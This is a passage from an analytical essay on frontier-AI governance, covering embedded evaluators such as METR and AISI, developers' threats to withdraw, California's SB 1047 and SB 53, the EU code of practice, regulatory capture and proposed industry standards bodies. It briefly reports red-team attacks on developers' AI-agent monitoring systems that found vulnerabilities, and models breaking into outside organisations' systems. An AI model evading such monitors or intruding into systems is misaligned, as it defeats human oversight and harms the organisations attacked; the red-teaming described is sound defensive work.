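The assessment supports the claim that working closely with a developer provides knowledge that outsiders lack. Only someone with the private August report could have discovered how it differed from the public one. Mowshowitz also notes that data on the public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace, but that adding data on unreleased models made this interpretation hard to defend.

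METR has found other problems from inside companies. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported that another employee, working with someone from Redwood Research, had done the same at OpenAI.

All this knowledge came from access, and METR might have gotten it without drafting anything. AISI, which had no part in the first RSP, read models' full reasoning and tested them with safeguards removed. Drafting the template may have helped METR earn Anthropic's trust, but almost three years passed between the proposal and the assessment, and by then Anthropic had other reasons to want a credible outside reviewer.

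The main evidence that METR goes easy on its own work is that none of the titles or summaries on its *Updates* page, from June 2023 to November 2026, describes a study of whether companies' safety frameworks have reduced risk. The page does list a comparison of the frameworks and a directory of them. METR has also criticised how Anthropic argues from its data, and in January 2025 it argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. METR is well placed to study whether the frameworks have reduced risk, but another organisation would be a better choice because METR would be judging its own idea.

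METR has publicly criticized Anthropic without losing its cooperation, which METR's critics might not expect. In May 2026 METR said publicly that an Anthropic report did not support the report's conclusion, and within months Anthropic gave METR more access. But Anthropic is only one company, and it advertises its concern for safety. The November charge of understatement embarrassed Anthropic, but the findings could have been more awkward. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, and investors may welcome news of faster progress from a company preparing to go public. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a finished model is too dangerous to use.

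Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could identify evaluators who were too friendly, but this would not stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access.

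## Whether developers withdraw when more is asked

The third premise of the engagement argument is that developers will withdraw from people who ask too much of them. Anthropic, for example, is free to end METR's access. Withdrawal can mean at least five different acts, and some would harm the developer far more than others.

| Act | Cost to the developer | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ending test access | Very little money, and some embarrassment if anyone finds out | Findings that depend on unreleased models or models without safeguards |
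| Declining to sign | Some goodwill, and sometimes an easier way to show compliance with a law | A public promise to hold the company to |
| Holding back a product | Sales in one market for as long as the delay lasts | Use of the product in that market |
| Moving operations | Staff, offices and possibly customers | Jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some legal authority over the company |
| Lobbying or suing | Fees and campaign money, which a large developer can easily afford | The rule, if the company wins |

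Only ending cooperation with evaluators directly takes away the models, internal results and staff time they need. A company that refuses to sign a pledge or sues a state can still let testers use its models.

### Threats to leave

People who warn that a developer will leave are usually trying to stop or soften a rule. A company has a reason to give this warning whether or not it would really leave. If legislators then soften the rule, the company never has to show whether it meant it.

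Leaving a large market is expensive, so a rule would have to be very costly before withdrawing made commercial sense. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. The 3 per cent fine then equals 15 per cent of its European revenue. If the developer keeps more than 15 cents of every euro its European customers pay, after the cost of serving them, it would lose more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine every year. It could not simply budget for fines, however, because the European Commission can also order a model off the market.

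Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known warning in May 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe*. He told Reuters that the current draft would overregulate, but he had heard it was "going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, answered that legislators would not let Altman blackmail them. Altman wrote within two days of his remarks that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Decoder (2023) thought the company had never intended to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

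OpenAI stayed in the EU, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice in full. Altman had never announced a plan to leave, and the final Act differed from the draft he had complained about, so the episode can't show what OpenAI would have done under that draft. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default.

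### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 also warned that developers would leave. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols similar to the companies' own safety frameworks, and the state could have sued over inadequate protocols before any harm occurred.

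That August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but he did not say that OpenAI would leave. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up its customers in California as well as its offices there.

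Anthropic bargained instead. In a July letter to the chair of a legislative committee, Anthropic (2024) listed the changes it wanted and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. If they made only some, it might or might not support the bill. Four weeks later, after legislators had amended the bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was halfway between the original and the one the company had proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

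| Subject | What Anthropic asked for in July | What Amodei reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits before any harm | Allow them only over missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to step in early |
| Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Abolish it | Gone, but another agency had some of its powers and could set binding requirements for auditors |
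| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | Extend it from 72 hours to 15 days | Still too short |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove them | Still in the bill |
| Whistleblower protection | Limit it to false statements about the protocols and failure to follow them | Still too broad |

Anthropic wrote that its own RSP was a reasonable burden for any company able to train a model covered by the bill, and wanted the law to require every such company to publish a safety framework. It also accepted that a developer with a poor framework should share liability if a catastrophe resulted. But it did not want the state to decide what the frameworks contained, or to punish a company for a weak one before anything had gone wrong. Neither letter threatened to leave California or to stop cooperating with testers.

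Wiener's amendments won qualified approval from one developer, Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like Anthropic could probably manage the burden, but he did not endorse it. Other opponents moved less. Kwon's letter opposing the bill came after the main amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. A day after Amodei's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), urged Newsom to veto the bill as premature and a duplication of federal efforts.

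Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Fear of losing them may have influenced him, but the message does not show whether it did. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether any company would have left.

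OpenAI's behaviour that August is more informative. It opposed SB 1047 and, about a week later, signed its first access agreement with the US safety institute. It had argued that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government, so the agreement may have helped its case against a state law. Even so, a serious attempt to pass a binding law did not stop OpenAI from giving government testers access to its models.

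### State laws that passed

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that it would prefer a federal law but could not wait for Washington to agree on one.

No frontier developer has announced that it is leaving California because of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were unfounded, because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. New York's RAISE Act has not yet tested how developers respond, because it is not due to take effect until January 2027.

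Companies and their backers have continued to fight state rules in other ways. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York assembly and was running for Congress. The next month xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Even if no developer relocates, the threat of a well-funded opponent could discourage other legislators from proposing strict bills.

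### Europe's code and Europe's law

Developers could refuse to sign the EU's code of practice without leaving Europe, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already said signatories could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta could have accepted only the safety and security chapter.

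xAI did exactly that, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It complained that the code's copyright provisions went too far. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. For xAI, at least, the measures against catastrophic risk were the acceptable part.

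Meta gave up fairly little by refusing to sign the EU code of practice. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), but Meta could still comply with the AI Act in its own way. The American government was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so refusing may even have helped Meta in Washington.

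The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. A team that small will still need the companies' engineers to explain willingly how their systems work. A legal right to a model does not guarantee that help, which is a point in favour of the engagement argument.

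The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026), whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about security, while others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henning (2026) reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

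OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, were among the companies that received security requests. Their models had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer, and both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents, so the companies had grounds to contest the requests. There is no public sign that either company left the EU in response.

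Virkkunen also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. If the Commission keeps asking, a developer that shuts out an evaluator may have to explain itself to a regulator. Developers would then have more reason not to end access than they have had so far.

Meta kept releasing models after enforcement of the AI Act began. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 7 December, it brought its Muse agent, which can book trips and buy things for users, to the EU, three months after the American launch. British users waited almost as long, getting the agent only two weeks before EU users did (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). The AI Act does not apply in Britain, so it is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

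Some earlier delays did have a regulatory cause. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023 after the Irish data protection authority raised questions about privacy, and released it there a month later. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images and other media as well as text) from the EU. Its main complaint was about how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data. Holding back a product is therefore a form of withdrawal that does happen, though these disputes were about personal data, not tests for dangerous capabilities.

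A developer could also quietly keep its newest version out of Europe. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The article also quotes a Commission spokesman's warning that the EU could itself "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. So far the Commission has mostly asked for information, which burdens a company much less than a delayed launch would.

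### The missing case of lost access

There is no documented case of a frontier developer cutting off an evaluation organisation or a safety institute because of stricter demands or critical findings. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but the US government's request to hold back new models is a more likely explanation than retaliation. Several companies also failed to give AISI early access in 2023 and 2024, but AISI had not yet published anything they might have objected to.

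Evaluators published serious criticism in 2026. AISI reported twice on the July incident, and METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the spring and again in November. If a developer cut off its critics half the time, the chance of seeing no cut-off after four such reports would be about 6 per cent. If it did so one time in five, the chance would be about 41 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence against routine retaliation but hardly any against occasional retaliation. All four reports were also mainly about Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety to protect. If the Mythos 5.1 decision was retaliation, then retaliation followed one of the four reports.

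If a developer cut off an evaluator's access, outsiders might not hear about it. METR has accepted confidentiality terms that could hide such a decision, and the British government will not name the developers that cooperate with AISI. An evaluator that hopes to regain access also has a reason to keep quiet.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on the site. It said their method of collecting data broke its rules. The researchers had gathered the data through a browser extension that volunteers installed. The case became public because they did not depend on Facebook's permission and could complain openly.

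Evaluators may also avoid the requests most likely to make a developer withdraw, such as asking for the right to delay a launch, in which case no developer has to refuse them. And a developer seldom needs to end a relationship when it can turn down one request at a time, as Anthropic was entitled to do during METR's autumn assessment. Such partial refusals are well documented. They leave evaluators with less evidence than they want, but an evaluator that asks for ten things and gets six may still learn more than one that asks for four.

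### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on safety limits, and the government wanted fewer. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

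The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

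Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

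Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant the petition, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

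The government could impose losses far greater than the value of the contract, but Anthropic still refused to provide Claude on the government's terms. The courts protected Anthropic from the government's punishment only partly, and only months later. Few outside groups have anything like the government's power, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat METR. It does show that a developer will sometimes accept very large losses to keep a limit it cares about.

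Anthropic kept cooperating with government testers while it fought another part of the government in court. Its agreement with CAISI was still in force in May, two months after the designation, and in June it offered the government more early access to get export restrictions lifted. It may have wanted to avoid a second dispute, or it may have seen testing as useful in itself.

The ruling could make other developers more reluctant to promise limits on how customers use their models. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A company that could lose billions by keeping a safety restriction may refuse to adopt one, even when advocates ask politely and ask for little.

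### Which withdrawal premise 3 can rest on

Premise 3 depends mainly on the risk that developers will end or narrow test access. A developer loses little by doing so and can do it quietly, and evaluators have no other source of unreleased models. METR or AISI can reasonably consider that risk when deciding what to ask for, but the argument for it rests on developers' incentives, because no public case links a cut-off to an evaluator's demands.

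Developers' other refusals had clearer causes. Anthropic withheld its support for SB 1047 because of the prospect of lawsuits before any harm and a new agency with broad powers. Companies rejected parts or all of the EU code because of copyright rules and legal uncertainty, and privacy law delayed products. None of these disputes began with a request for a harder test or a stricter capability threshold. Relocation provides almost no evidence that developers withdraw when more is asked of them, since the companies stayed where they were and moving would not have freed them from rules that apply wherever they sell.

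There is much stronger evidence that developers and their allies fight binding rules than that developers stop cooperating because of them. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047 and agreed to government testing within the same month. A legislator who proposes a strict bill should expect expensive opposition, but so far has little reason to expect developers to cut off testers' access because of it.

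## The charge of regulatory capture

A developer can keep cooperating and still get a weaker rule by helping to write it. Critics of the engagement argument call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, though this is easy to allege and hard to prove.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of capture in 1971. He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His classic examples were occupational licensing and state weight limits for trucks, both of which can protect established businesses from competitors. Stigler also proposed detecting capture by seeing who gains from a rule and inferring that the rule was intended to help them.

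Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. Almost every regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should supply three things:

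1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show that it is wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence of a motive does not meet this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new regulator. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

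Influence alone does not meet the test either. Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and California's legislators made several of them. That satisfies the third requirement and part of the second. But a critic who calls it capture must also show that the amended bill served the public worse, because there would be the same letters and amendments if the changes had only removed a pointless burden.

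People disagree most about the first requirement. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one possible measure of the public interest is the intent of the statutes a legislature has passed. This measure works better in Europe, which has the AI Act, than in Washington, where Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety. It also means that a safety framework a company writes for itself is not capture, because there is no regulation to capture. The charge applies once officials copy the framework into law or accept it instead of a law.

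Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of a rule but the public is still better off than with no rule. They call it strong if the public would do better without the rule or with a completely new one. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six interviewees from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence that the experts named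 most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics outside the industry as out of date |
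| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Some experts counted voluntary safety commitments as agenda-setting. They worried that Anthropic's RSP and the 2023 White House commitments would in effect determine what regulators discussed. The former congressional staffer thought that a large company might want the law to codify its existing practices, so that it would avoid spending more on compliance while its competitors had to reach the same level. Proponents of the engagement argument also hope for codification, but they expect it to raise standards. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial and that they do not mean to accuse companies of joining such commitments thoughtlessly.

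Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also had trouble with the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 interviews, but the experts named 14 goals in all, including innovation, privacy and community empowerment.

The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, but a channel that everyone mentions may still have little effect on policy. The researchers also showed the experts a table of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They did not choose the experts at random, and they looked only for harmful influence on American policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Evidence about channels of influence helps mainly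 with the third part of the test. It shows that companies are trying to influence policy, but not how much they have changed any particular rule.

### Heavy rules or light rules

People use "capture" for two opposite accusations. One is that the largest developers want heavy rules, because they can afford the lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot. The other is that they want light rules so that they can do as they like. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of regulation "corrosive capture" and think much of the recent discussion of capture is really about this. One of their examples is federal preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

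Opponents of AI regulation often cite capture as a reason for caution. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who act hastily may expose the public to capture because they depend on dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator because of the danger of capture, but acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' warnings about capture are sincere, since the warnings seem to serve the companies' interests.

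The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed AI companies using rules against competitors. One said this was not currently a goal of the companies, and another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The cost of a rule cannot settle which accusation is right, because a rule can favour large companies even if nobody intended it to. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. The companies' requests are better evidence.

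| Evidence | If large developers want to exclude rivals | If large developers want to stay free |
|---|---|---|
| Private requests | Licences, and duties that also cover small developers | Exemptions, later deadlines and vaguer wording |
| Response to an exemption for small developers | They oppose it | They accept it and try to weaken the remaining duties |
| Main critics of the final rule | Start-ups and open-source developers | Safety and consumer groups |
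| Conduct after the rule passes | They defend it and want it enforced against newcomers | They seek delays, preemption or repeal |

The fight over SB 1047 fits the last column better. The bill covered only very expensive models, so it would have done little to hold back small start-ups. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic asked for later deadlines and fewer grounds for lawsuits. Anthropic's wish for a law requiring safety frameworks is harder to classify, because such a law would make large rivals do what Anthropic already did. A company could also want both kinds of rule, such as a light federal law that overrides strict state laws and a certificate that newcomers find hard to get.

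### The drafting of the EU Code

In September 2024, thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the EU's code of practice, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts, as Kroet reported. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, draws on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders to describe who could reach the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it was looking for evidence of such influence.

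Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and insiders said the AI Office had not distributed the minutes as promised. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

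Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers in the process. They did heavily outnumber developers. But according to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups were taking a complaint about this to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.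 Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read.

Unequal access is not capture in itself, because people who write rules for testing AI models need to talk to those who build them. What matters more is how the text changed. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft with the third, which came out in March 2025:

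| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers had to assess | An optional risk, except in limited circumstances |
| Data sets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Use of the model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

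The change on discrimination comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. Critics can cite the AI Act itself as evidence of the public interest, since Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks it is concerned with. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the new list of mandatory risks included neither. Members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to reject the code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The text had clearly moved in the companies' direction, and Google and Microsoft had asked for exactly this change, in identical wording, in papers they sent to EU member states.

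The drafters may have had a legal reason for the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT thinks this reading of the Act is too narrow, but the drafters could have reached it without any lobbying. The US government was also pressing the Commission over the code, and the Commission itself had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive.

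Still, Carpenter and Moss require only that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, and a request for a specific change, followed by that change, is good evidence of that. The third draft's treatment of discrimination therefore looks like weak capture. It was weak because developers would still have faced more demands under the draft than with no code. The copyright changes are less clearly capture. Meta argued that the code went beyond the Act, and if that was true of the copyright measures, softening them brought the text closer to what legislators had agreed.

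The parts of the code on catastrophic risk show much less evidence of capture. The second draft treated nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight as systemic risks, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that the third draft made them optional. A non-profit worker who followed the drafting told the group that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright.

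Defenders of the code can reply that independent experts wrote it. The chairs presented the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as their own work and gave participants until 30 March to send written comments. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies wrote the code, but the experts still knew that the companies could refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation.

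One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters would concede enough to get them. This is the engagement argument applied to regulation, and the need for signatures gave the companies influence over the text even though the chairs were independent. The drafters did not concede everything, however, since Meta refused to sign the final version.

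Campaigners had a similar dilemma. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would fall further without them. One who stayed said taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result.

### Standards bodies that the industry pays for

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) makes a related complaint about the technical standards that accompany the AI Act. These are written by private organisations that industry has historically dominated, and for the first time such standards will cover fundamental rights as well as matters like machine safety. In 2026 the leading American developers proposed a new standards body for frontier AI, to be funded mostly by the industry.

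Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body around the time of the G7 summit in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* called the proposal obviously self-serving but said governments could build on it. Hassabis gave the details in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

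Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

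Other plans differ mainly in the power they give to government. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. But his company, Anthropic, has been working with Google and OpenAI on a standards body, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

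| Plan | Who would run it | Role of government | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A standards body with independent experts on its board | Oversight | None at first, possibly later |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026 | A body set up by the three companies | No oversight, according to press reports | None reported |
| Amodei, 2026 | A federal agency | Full control | Yes, from the start |

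It is too early to call any of these plans regulatory capture. No standards body is operating, and there is no federal statute on frontier safety that one could weaken. Hassabis's plan could make testing stricter than it is under the existing voluntary system. Companies are promoting the plan, but that meets only part of the third requirement.

The reported change between July and September is more worrying. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now plan to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that they first wanted federal oversight and still take FINRA as their model. Without a federal supervisor, the new body would lack an important part of that model. The companies may have dropped oversight because it was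 inconvenient, which would be evidence of intent, or because they were tired of waiting for a divided administration.

Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier, so it would not burden most start-ups, which counts against the accusation that Google wants to shut out small rivals. But a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would have to take tests the leaders had helped to design. The mandatory version could also apply to models from any country. A standard that kept out cheap and capable Chinese models would greatly benefit American developers, even if the safety reasons for it were sound.

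The accusation that the proposal would regulate companies lightly is more plausible given who supports it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads a safety research organisation, said he understood the pragmatic case but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective. If the companies had a say in that decision, they could keep the system voluntary for years.

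Companies reply that they have to be involved because they have most of the expertise. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, agree that people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, but they would not let any money from AI companies pay for the specifications that define "safe". They compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, companies would pay for shared testing equipment and lend engineers, while public-interest organisations carried out the evaluations, so a regulator could use the companies' knowledge without giving them control of the standard. Companies would also have to promise money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

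Another reply is that some companies have backed rules that would constrain them. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is only modest evidence of this, because the company already published a safety framework. Amodei's proposed agency would constrain Anthropic more, since it could stop the company from releasing a finished model. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that every developer wants light rules. But Axios notes that the federal government had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so Anthropic may have preferred a predictable agency to improvised orders. A chief executive also risks little by proposing an agency that Congress is unlikely to create soon. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

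Amodei's two positions are compatible if Anthropic treats the joint body as a temporary measure and keeps lobbying for the agency, but they would be harder to reconcile if the company cited its membership of the body as a reason not to create the agency. The most informative evidence about the joint body will come when a model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic fails a test shortly before launch. If the body publishes the result and the company delays the release, the charge of capture will be much harder to sustain.

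## The charge of safety-washing

A developer can also mislead people about safety without influencing any rule. Safety-washing means using safety language, pledges or research to make an activity look safer than it is. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", the same charge about environmental claims. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, was early to apply it to AI. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it criticised Rishi Sunak for seeking advice on AI from Elon Musk, whom it accused of ignoring his own safety engineers.

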